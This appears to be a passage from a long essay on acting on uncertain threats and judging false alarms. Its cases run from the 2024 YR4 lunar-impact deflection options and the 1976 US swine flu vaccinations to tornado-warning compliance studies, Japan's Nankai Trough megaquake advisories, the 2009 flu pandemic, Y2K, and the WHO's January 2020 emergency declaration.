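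The best time for a deflection was November 2028, when the asteroid would be closest to the Sun. Moving it across the full width of the Moon would then take a change in speed of 0.22 cm/s. This is about a third of what the formula for nearly circular orbits gives, because the asteroid's orbit is very elongated and a push near the Sun has a larger effect. A deflection fifty days before impact would take a change of 310 cm/s.

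Pushing the asteroid too hard could break it into large pieces that might still hit the Moon. Barbee and colleagues therefore limit its change in velocity to a tenth of the speed needed to escape its gravity. For 2024 YR4, that limit was 0.50 cm/s at the highest estimated mass, about 711,000 tonnes, but only 0.18 cm/s at the lowest, about 51,000 tonnes, which is less than a full deflection could require. A single 72 kg spacecraft could move the heaviest version across about 80% of the Moon's width, while fully deflecting the lightest would take sixteen spacecraft of about 2 kg each.

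Engineers needed to survey the asteroid before they could choose between these designs, but a new survey spacecraft would ideally launch in late 2028, months after the deflection mission had to leave. Barbee and colleagues conclude that deflection by collision was impractical.

Destroying the asteroid left more time. The aim would be to break it into fragments no more than 10 metres across and scatter them widely at least three months before the encounter. Pushing too hard is not a problem when the goal is destruction, so the mission could be designed for the heaviest plausible asteroid. Calculations suggest that a spacecraft could break up an asteroid as large as 81 metres across by hitting it, and the largest plausible size for this one is about 75 metres. A government could therefore have waited for the June 2028 observations and still had almost four years until the last launch date.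 Barbee and colleagues would still prefer to survey the asteroid first.

Even a spacecraft already built and waiting could not practically have launched until December 2025, about 11 months after the asteroid's discovery, and it would not have reached the asteroid until early 2027.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) settled the question sooner and without a new mission. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes observations on 18 and 26 February 2026, the only two dates that year when the asteroid was bright enough and had enough suitable reference stars nearby. It was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected. The new measurements reduced the standard deviation from 23,000 km to 720 km and showed that the asteroid would pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. If it had been heading for the Moon's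 centre, the same measurements would have raised the probability of impact from 4% to about 93%.

The result came more than two years before telescopes on the ground could see the asteroid again. It also came before the dates for diverting Psyche and OSIRIS-APEX, so NASA did not have to decide whether to sacrifice part of another mission for a 4% risk. But a new reconnaissance spacecraft would have taken at least three years to build. To launch it in late 2028, NASA would have had to commit by late 2025, a few months before the JWST observations.

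## The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

Space agencies had agreed on thresholds for action by the time 2024 YR4 appeared. When a new flu virus appeared in the United States in 1976, the government had no such threshold for a pandemic, and its advisers would not tell the President how likely one was. Even so, less than six weeks after scientists identified the virus at a single army camp, he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, but the virus never spread beyond the camp.

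The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, wrote it for the next health secretary, who wanted lessons for future decisions. The main defence is *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by David Sencer and Donald Millar. Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency in Atlanta, and Millar managed the programme there.

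### From Fort Dix to the President's announcement

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with coughs and fevers. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. On 12 February the CDC identified swine flu in him and three other soldiers. By March doctors had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests pointed to many more infections. Sencer and Millar put the total at more than 200, while Neustadt and Fineberg put it at up to 500.

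The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins also differed sharply from those of the flu already in circulation, and the last two such changes, in 1957 and 1968, had led to pandemics. But nobody could find a case of human transmission outside Fort Dix, where an ordinary strain called Victoria had displaced the new one.

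Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. They would normally slaughter the roosters at that point, and according to Sencer and Millar, restarting production would then take several months. The deadline for ordering a new vaccine was about two weeks away.

The CDC's vaccination advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought one was very likely. Nobody argued for a figure at the meeting, because the members considered their estimates personal hunches, not science. They agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to administer it, but did not decide whether to vaccinate people.

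In a memorandum dated 13 March, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter and called the situation "go or no go". He recommended that the government buy vaccine for everyone and aim to inject 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

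Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, asked what the probability was, and an official replied that it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that it was above zero. That was enough for him, because no politician could defend having done nothing if the pandemic came. That same day he wrote to the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". When President Gerald Ford took up the question on 22 March, Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, also refused to give a number, except once when he said "one to 99".

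On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised theirs. One participant later regretted not saying that injections should wait for evidence of a real threat. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and by mid-April Congress had voted $135 million for it.

Under the cost-loss rule, the missing probability could have determined whether to act. Sencer's memorandum includes an estimate that the 1968–69 pandemic cost the country $3.2 billion. Suppose half the population takes the vaccine and it protects 70% of them, which is about what experts then believed. The programme would then prevent 35% of the loss, or about $1.1 billion, and the trigger probability would be 12%. Some of the advisers' private estimates were above 12% and others were below it.

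A repeat of 1918 would justify a much lower trigger. The 1918 death rate was about 30 times that of 1968, so if the other losses rose in proportion, the trigger would be about 0.4%. That trigger applies to the chance that the virus both spreads and is that deadly. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had in mind a 2% chance of each, for a combined chance of 0.04%, which is below the trigger. If the chance of spread were 20% and the chance of such severity were still 2%, the combined chance would be 0.4%, about equal to the trigger.

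### Liability, injections and the halt

Children had been the main spreaders of flu in earlier pandemics, but trials in the spring found that a single dose of vaccine worked badly in them. One type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or a high fever, and the other gave too little protection. Two doses of the milder type worked, but by the time this was clear in November, there was only enough of it for about one child in twelve.

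Legal liability caused the bigger delay. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against a manufacturer for failing to warn a family about the risks of polio vaccine. Insurers now feared the cost of defending lawsuits from 200 million people, even if most claims were baseless. On 25 June they told the government that they would not cover swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to bottle it without insurance.

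Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown lung disease. Laboratory tests soon ruled out flu (the illness became known as Legionnaires' disease), but the scare had increased support for the bill. Ford signed it on 12 August. The law required anyone harmed by the vaccine to claim against the federal government, which could recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. It took effect on 1 October, and injections began that day.

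On 11 October, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic. Nine states suspended injections. Millar pointed out that of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 die on any given day. Among a million vaccinated people of that age, at least 100 would therefore die within a day of their injections even if the vaccine were harmless. Most of the suspensions ended within days, and injections peaked at 6.4 million a week in mid-November.

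Later that month a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. A quick survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested a higher risk among vaccinated people, though not all of the CDC's advisers were convinced. The consent form had to state the risk, and nobody yet knew what it was. Ford agreed to halt the programme on 16 December.

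### Making the vaccine without injecting it

The production deadline applied only to making the vaccine. At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. In a letter that spring, Alexander suggested holding back if there were no further outbreaks by September. By June, Sabin had come to agree. The southern hemisphere's flu season was about to peak, and no swine flu had appeared there. Sabin wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two if the virus returned.

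Sencer replied that flu would outrun any such campaign. CDC staff had compared the time needed for vaccination with the speed of the last two pandemics:

| Time from the first detection of the virus | 1957 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First civilian outbreak | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Outbreaks in a third of US states | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Peak | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |

They estimated that it would take two to four weeks to hire and train people, and about seven more to inject 160 million people with 4,000 jet injectors. Immunity takes another two weeks to develop, so the last people vaccinated would be protected 11 to 13 weeks after the virus reappeared. That would be too late to prevent the first outbreaks and probably too late to protect a third of the states, which is why the staff rejected storing the vaccine. But it would still be one to four weeks before the peak, and most people would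 have been vaccinated earlier.

Neustadt and Fineberg also question two of the assumptions. The staff did not consider training people in advance, like army reservists, or working on Sundays. With both changes, and one or two weeks to deliver the vaccine, the campaign would take seven or eight weeks. Everyone would then be immune after nine or ten weeks, about when the 1957 virus reached a third of the states and before the 1968 virus did.

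The CDC's timetable required about 23 million injections a week, almost four times as many as the programme actually gave in the best week of November. People would probably have hurried if the disease had been spreading, and some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have finished within two months. But slow injections were also a problem for Sencer's plan, because only about one American in five would have had the vaccine if the virus had returned in mid-December.

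A more serious weakness of storing the vaccine is that the response starts only when someone detects the virus. The staff study left out the time needed to confirm a new outbreak, and a few weeks' delay would use up the whole margin before the peak.

It is possible to estimate how well a late campaign would have had to work. The first estimate of the vaccine's risk, made after the halt, was one death from Guillain-Barré syndrome per two million people vaccinated. Vaccinating 100 million people would then cause about 50 deaths. The memorandum puts deaths in the 1968–69 pandemic at 33,000, and under the earlier assumptions early vaccination would prevent about 11,500 of them. Storing the vaccine avoids the 50 deaths if no pandemic comes, but saves fewer lives if one does. Counting only deaths, storage is better if a late campaign would save at least this share of the lives that early vaccination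 would save:

| Chance of a pandemic when injections begin | Share of lives a late campaign must save |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 10% | 96% |

In a pandemic as deadly as 1918, the share would be about 97% even at a probability of 0.5%.

The choice therefore depended heavily on the probability in October, which nobody had estimated. Suppose it was 10% in March, and a pandemic virus would have had an 80% chance of causing a detectable outbreak somewhere by the end of September. With no outbreak, the probability falls to about 2%, or to about 5% if the chance of detection was only 50%. Sencer and Millar warn against reading too much into a quiet summer, because in 1918 widespread outbreaks began only in late summer, after a first one at an army camp in Kansas, but by October 1976 late summer had also passed.

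Storage was therefore not clearly better in terms of deaths alone, especially if a severe pandemic was possible. It would also have saved relatively little money, since the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the $134 million budget and the government would have bought it anyway. The case for storage is stronger if we also count the lawsuits, the damage to the CDC's reputation and the people who were paralysed but survived.

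### The World Health Organization's decision to wait

The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered flu experts in Geneva on 7 and 8 April. The experts listed three options for countries able to make a vaccine: store it in bulk, add the new strain to the usual winter vaccine, or make a separate one. They also recommended closer surveillance, and in effect made the timing of vaccination depend on reports of further outbreaks.

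The WHO was initially close to the American position. One of its three observers at the CDC meeting on 10 March remarked that it was probably safest to vaccinate. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes the WHO's later decision to wait mainly to other countries' limited capacity to make vaccine. Britain's main manufacturer made just over a million doses a year and might have managed three million in an emergency, while most countries made none. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox campaign and met European manufacturers about the new virus, wrote in 1979 that the decision to wait looked sound in retrospect but was "borne of necessity".

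The experts also worried about causing panic, and that countries without ordinary vaccine might use one made from weakened live virus. Such a vaccine was cheaper and easier to produce, but the virus might regain its strength or combine with another flu strain. Dehner argues that these constraints led the experts, perhaps unconsciously, to play down the threat. The experts' report highlighted a British experiment in which six volunteers caught the new virus and none became seriously ill. But researchers had first grown that virus in eggs several times, which tends to weaken it.

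The evidence for this account is good but not neutral, since much of it comes from Henderson and Millar, who both worked for the CDC and had reason to think others would have followed the American plan if they could. Walter Dowdle, the CDC's chief flu virologist, helped draft the Geneva recommendations and told Dehner that he fully agreed with them. He also said that by April even poor surveillance should have detected something if the virus was spreading. So the experts had a scientific reason to wait as well as a practical one.

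Dehner's harshest judgement is that the WHO's advice would have failed in a real pandemic. Surveillance was patchy, especially in poorer countries, and was unlikely to find the virus before it had caused regional epidemics. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics peaked less than six months after the virus was discovered, and vaccine arrived too late both times. Storing vaccine in bulk would also have been slower than the plan that CDC staff analysed, which assumed that bottled vaccine was already in the states. American manufacturers took weeks to turn bulk vaccine into usable doses. Countries that waited for another outbreak before starting production would have had no chance of having vaccine in time. But as Dehner acknowledges, it is hard to see what else the experts could have recommended to countries that couldn't make the vaccine.

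### What the programme cost

Sencer and Millar give the direct cost as $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. Manufacturers had made more than 156 million doses by the time vaccinations were halted, so the government ended up stockpiling over 100 million anyway. Insurers collected $8.5 million in premiums for covering the manufacturers against negligence. The budget doesn't include the time state health workers took from other work, such as measles and polio vaccination.

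By January 1977 the CDC's surveillance data suggested that vaccinated people were eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome. Their risk was still only about one in 105,000. For 40 million people, that implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths, of which roughly a tenth would have happened without the vaccine. Some epidemiologists wondered whether doctors were simply looking harder for the disease in vaccinated patients. In 2006, Sencer and Millar reported a consensus that there had been an excess of cases, but still considered the cause unclear.

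They also argue that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. The figures support this. In a pandemic like the one in 1968, flu would kill about 280 of every two million people, and the vaccine would save nearly 200 of them for each death it caused. Counting deaths alone, vaccination was worth the risk if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.5%.

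The damage to public confidence is harder to measure. In a Gallup poll published at the end of August, 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, and the share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths. The New York Times published an article headlined "Swine Flu Fiasco" within days of the halt, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg in the WHO's journal, records that the credibility of public health suffered. But most of the evidence from the time concerns doctors, journalists and politicians. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it.

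### Which criticisms depend on hindsight

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for tying several decisions together. The government had two weeks to order the vaccine but months to decide whether to inject it, and Sencer's memorandum presented both as one urgent choice. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, since Alexander raised the point before Sencer wrote the memorandum. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, also asked before the announcement whether the government could order the vaccine first and decide on distribution later. Officials told him that air travel would spread the virus too fast.

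They also object that nobody planned when to review the decision or said what evidence would change it. On 19 July Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists by then thought the odds were falling every week, but Cooper's answer couldn't reflect this because it treated the probability as unknown. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. But the first two reviews had no stated assumptions to check against the evidence, so it is hard to see what could have led officials to stop. Alexander had asked for such criteria in March, so this criticism could also have been made at the time.

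The legal trouble was partly foreseeable. In January, before anyone had identified the virus, CDC staff proposed a law on compensation for vaccine injuries, and the proposal came back with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." But insurers had never refused to cover a vaccination programme, and Neustadt and Fineberg accept that Mathews could hardly have predicted that they would.

Officials could also have prepared the public for deaths like those in Pittsburgh, since Millar's figures came from ordinary mortality rates. They had discussed the problem but feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. Guillain-Barré syndrome was only partly foreseeable. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance for side effects, expected some neurological complications and had this one on a short list, but he could not have known how common it would be. Officials could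 have decided in advance what to do if such a complication appeared while there was still no pandemic.

Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating is "worthy of serious question and debate". They think Ford's personal announcement was a mistake because it made the programme look political and made it harder to change. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its presentation to Mathews, although Sencer's memorandum cites that pandemic's 450,000 American deaths in its second numbered fact.

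They mainly argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. A needless campaign costs little, they write, and a pandemic costs an astronomical amount. This is the cost-loss rule without the probability of a pandemic, and by that reasoning the government should vaccinate everyone whenever a new strain passes between a few people. The argument is much stronger as a defence of ordering the vaccine, which Neustadt and Fineberg don't oppose. They accept that some positive response was certain in March 1976, given what the experts believed.

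Hindsight matters most in judging their alternative. They would wait for proof that the virus was deadly before vaccinating a whole population against a feared repeat of 1918, and they acknowledge that this means waiting until people somewhere have died of it. That rule would have avoided the false alarm in 1976, but in a real pandemic it would have worked only if doctors had recognised those deaths early enough to leave about two months for vaccination, and nobody had tested whether doctors could do that.

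## What false alarms do to trust, and how to judge them afterwards

The swine flu vaccinations damaged the CDC's reputation, but nobody established whether they made Americans less willing to act on the next warning. If people stop listening after a few false alarms, the trigger should be higher than the simple cost-loss rule suggests.

### Raising the trigger to keep people listening

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) begins by assigning dollar values to Aesop's fable. Responding to a shout costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill about three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to nine shouts in ten are false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

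To allow for such villagers, Roulston and Smith assume that only a share *q* of people act on a warning. If the probability of the event is *p*, the expected cost after a warning is

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*.

A lower trigger produces more false alarms, so they let compliance fall with the trigger *t*:

*q* = *t*^*λ*,

where *λ* measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If *λ* is zero, everyone always acts. With a trigger of 10%, 63% of people act if *λ* is 0.2, but only one in a thousand if it is 3.

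Suppose a response costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, so the usual trigger would be 1%. Users are fairly tolerant (*λ* = 0.2), and forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The formulas then give:

| Trigger | Warnings that are false | People who act | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 40% | 30.5 |
| 30% | 35% | 79% | 14.8 |
| 60% | 20% | 90% | 21.5 |
| 90% | 5% | 98% | 40.8 |

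The best trigger is about 30%, thirty times the cost-loss ratio of 1%. It misses some events that a 1% trigger would catch, but twice as many people act on each warning, and the average cost falls by half. For a very low cost-loss ratio and evenly spread forecasts, the best trigger is roughly √(*λ*/(*λ* + 2)). This is 58% when *λ* is 1, close to the 60% that the Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

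But evenly spread forecasts average 50%, so the event in this example happens half the time. Catastrophes are much rarer, and so are confident forecasts of them. If the event happens one time in ten and most forecasts are low, the best trigger for these users, by the same formulas, is about 6%. Using that trigger instead of 1% saves 17%.

When users are very intolerant of false alarms, changing the trigger hardly helps. With *λ* at 3 and the same one-in-ten event, the best trigger is a forecast probability of about 38%. Forecasts that high precede only about 11% of events, and only 5.5% of people act on them, so the warnings prevent less than 1% of the total loss. A 1% trigger would prevent almost nothing, because hardly anyone would respond. Roulston and Smith put the gain from raising the trigger below 5% for users this intolerant and events this rare.

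They also acknowledge that *λ* is poorly understood. They advise publishing the probability and letting people set their own triggers, so that forecasters don't have to guess how patient the public is.

### Evidence from tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more.

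Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a warning in their area, what they had done. For every 10 percentage points higher a county's false alarm ratio was, the odds that residents took any protective action were about 18% lower. But residents' impression of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people from acting if they barely notice them, so some other difference between counties may explain part of the result.

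A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States, where the average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, though respondents guessed 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a warning, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more inclined to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. The survey relied on self-reports, however, and people may respond to a real warning differently from how they say they would.

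The surveys make extreme intolerance unlikely. The correlations that Trainor and colleagues report imply that about 37% of respondents sheltered and only about 16% did nothing. If a quarter of warnings come true, the forecasters' effective trigger can hardly be above 25%. With *λ* at 3, fewer than 2% of people would then act. A sheltering rate of 37% implies that *λ* is at most about 0.7, even if false alarms are the only reason anyone doesn't shelter. Adjusting the trigger can help in that range, provided confident forecasts are common enough.

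A higher trigger also means more misses. American forecasters have issued fewer false alarms since about 2012, but they also detect fewer tornadoes in advance and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and lead times have about equal effects on casualties, so they doubt that improving one at the expense of the other would save lives.

Evacuating for a hurricane takes much more effort than sheltering in a basement for a few minutes. In 1996, people on the South Carolina coast evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms made landfall in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded the second time. According to Dillon in *Close encounters*, they found no evidence that the first false alarm had discouraged people from evacuating again. That is reassuring about a single false alarm, but the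 study didn't test what would happen after five. Dillon adds that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it.

The overall effect is therefore probably modest, but researchers still disagree. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the cry-wolf effect "still debatable". In September 2026, Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather warnings, told NPR Illinois that the effect is smaller than people expect, and that warning fatigue comes less from the number of warnings than from warnings that are repetitive or ineffective (*Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?*, 2026).

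### Whether an explanation helps

Economou and colleagues cite an argument that people need not lose faith in a warning system if they understand why a false alarm happened. The best support for this comes from explanations given in advance. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which participants used forecasts and official advice to decide whether to treat icy roads. They trusted the advice more and followed it more often when it came with a probability. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference.

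There is less evidence about explaining false alarms afterwards. The US weather service has no regular way to tell the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. Many people in Trainor and colleagues' survey distinguished between a justified warning that came to nothing and a blunder, so an explanation might change how they see a false alarm. But that distinction did not predict whether they took shelter. Giving a probability beforehand is the safer choice, because it also lets people know that most warnings may come to nothing.

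### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan issues earthquake advisories that are almost always false alarms. Two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck nearby. According to Yasumoto (2026), in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, the government responded by creating advisories for the week after earthquakes like the first. The chance that a megaquake (magnitude 8 or more) will follow is about 1%, according to AFP's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory week after powerful tremor* (2025).

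The first advisory came on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off southern Japan. It concerned the Nankai Trough, an 800 km undersea zone where the largest earthquakes reach magnitude 8 to 9 and happen every 100 to 200 years. The government asked people in 707 municipalities to check their preparations but otherwise carry on with daily life. Morikubo, in *南海トラフ地震臨時情報の発表を踏まえた政府の対応等について*, records that the government had decided in advance that the special alert would last one week. No megaquake came, and the alert ended on schedule.

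The 1% may have been too high in this case. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, point out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 recur in that area roughly every 30 years, probably without setting off a megaquake. They thought this one was probably too far from the main danger zone to make a megaquake much more likely.

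The advisory came during a holiday week. In western Kochi, one of the areas most at risk, at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings, costing hotels about 140 million yen ($948,000) (Free Malaysia Today, *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert*, 2024). The Shirahama resort closed its outdoor hot springs and cancelled its fireworks (Associated Press, *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?*, 2024). People stocked up on food even around Tokyo, outside the area at risk (Newsday, 2024).

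The Kochi cancellations cost about $100 a person. At a 1% chance of a megaquake, that is worth paying if staying away would prevent an expected loss of at least $10,000 per person in a megaquake. With a life valued at $1 million, close to the figure used for Vesuvius, that loss is equivalent to 1% of visitors dying, which is plausible on a coast exposed to a tsunami. But if the earthquake had raised the chance of a megaquake to only 0.1%, the cancellations would have been worth it only if a megaquake would have killed at least 10% of visitors, which is much harder to defend.

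Most residents did little in response to the advisory. A University of Tokyo survey that began the day after it was issued found that 83% of the 5,600 respondents in the affected prefectures had heard of it. Jiji Press's *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) reports that 21% took no action, about 20% checked their food and water, and only 2.1% changed their travel plans. Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the centre that ran the survey, thought people had paid more attention to the advice to carry on as normal than to the request for caution. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, compared survey answers with those from a year earlier and found little effect on preparedness.

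In a Cabinet Office survey, more than 60% of municipalities said they had been unsure how to respond, and 12.8% had not known what the system was or what it required of them. Some officials called the national response excessive, while others urged the government not to fear false alarms, according to Jiji Press's *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024).

Two later advisories for Japan's northern Pacific coast, in December 2025 and April 2026, each ended after a week without a megaquake. Adnkronos' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025) quotes a Cabinet Office official as saying that people had accepted the December advisory "calmly without much confusion". Their calm may reflect experience, but the advisory also covered a different region and did not fall in the summer holidays. The April advisory told residents of 182 municipalities to be ready to evacuate immediately,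 according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026).

Three false alarms from three advisories don't count against the system. If each advisory has a 1% chance of being right, there is only a 3% chance that at least one of the three would be right. Not every earthquake leads to an advisory, either. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that an expert panel found no sign of a higher Nankai Trough risk after an earthquake in Aichi on 8 November 2026.

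### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 scientists identified a new H1N1 flu virus in North America, and on 11 June the WHO declared a pandemic. Its criteria were based on how widely the virus was spreading between people, not how many it killed. The declaration activated contracts that several governments had signed to buy vaccine. Most cases were mild, and European countries ended up with millions of unused doses.

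Critics called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a false pandemic. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, the *BMJ* reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO flu guidance. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 the WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

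An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written *The Swine Flu Affair*, wrote the official review, which the WHO published in 2011. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, handling possible conflicts of interest poorly and lacking a consistent way to measure severity.

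The virus did cause a pandemic, so the declaration was not strictly a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and a later study led by Fatimah Dawood of the CDC estimated the real number at about 284,000. The mistake, if there was one, was to let a trigger based on spread start a response designed for a much deadlier disease.

### When a successful response looks like a false alarm

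Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting these programs. The US Commerce Department estimated that this work cost the country about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

We would expect a quiet New Year if the danger was imaginary, but also if it was real and the repairs worked. The more effective a response is, the less we can learn from a good outcome about whether it was needed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and that the repairs are 95% likely to prevent it. A quiet New Year should lower that 50% only to about 49%.

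Settling the question requires other evidence. Programmers found and corrected real date errors, and some errors they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. However, the economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small firms that had done little suffered few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because these countries and firms often relied less on computers and benefited from corrections that software suppliers had already made. Repairing critical systems was probably worthwhile, but many smaller users could probably have waited and fixed whatever broke.

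### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out. In experiments by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), participants read about medical decisions and gambles. They rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, even though the decision-maker had known exactly the same things. A fairer review of a false alarm would ask:

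- What did the decision-makers know, and what could they cheaply have found out?
- What did that evidence imply, given the costs of a false alarm and a miss and the value of waiting?
- Could they stop the response if the evidence changed, and had they decided what would make them stop?

The Nankai Trough advisory does well on this test. The government knew that a megaquake was unlikely, asked mainly for precautions that were easy to take, and set an end date. The closures are more doubtful, because many towns had to decide on them without clear guidance.

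In 2009, ordering vaccine was reasonable while nobody knew how deadly the virus would be. By the autumn there was good evidence that most cases were mild, but not every government could easily reduce its order. Britain had a break clause in its contract with Baxter but not in its contract with the other manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, so it had to negotiate a smaller purchase from GlaxoSmithKline.

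The year 2000 repairs had a fixed deadline, and programmers could test each system to see whether it needed work. A company that tested its payroll software, found no fault and left it alone responded sensibly, unlike one that replaced everything without testing, even though neither had problems at New Year.

Outcomes can still show that a forecast was bad. In Guadeloupe, Tomblin put the chance of a quiet ending at seven in eight, and the prefect put it at 1 in 10,000, so the quiet ending was almost 9,000 times as likely on Tomblin's estimate. That outcome discredits the prefect's certainty, but not the decision to evacuate.

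## Lockdown decisions in early 2020

Most official criticism of the response to Covid-19 has been that governments acted too late, whereas critics of the American government's response to the false alarm of 1976 said that it had done too much. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and by early April governments had told more than three billion people to stay at home. A lockdown here means a legal order to stay at home except for essential purposes. The dispute is over whether governments should have ordered lockdowns sooner, whether milder steps would have been enough, and whether the lockdowns did more good than harm.

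### The World Health Organization's all-or-nothing alarm

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that lets the head of the WHO declare a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises on whether an event qualifies. In January 2020 the WHO had no higher or lower level of formal alarm.

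The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, a step they considered restrictive and binary, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, there were still fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China, but they were in 18 countries and some patients had never been to China. Tedros declared the emergency that day.

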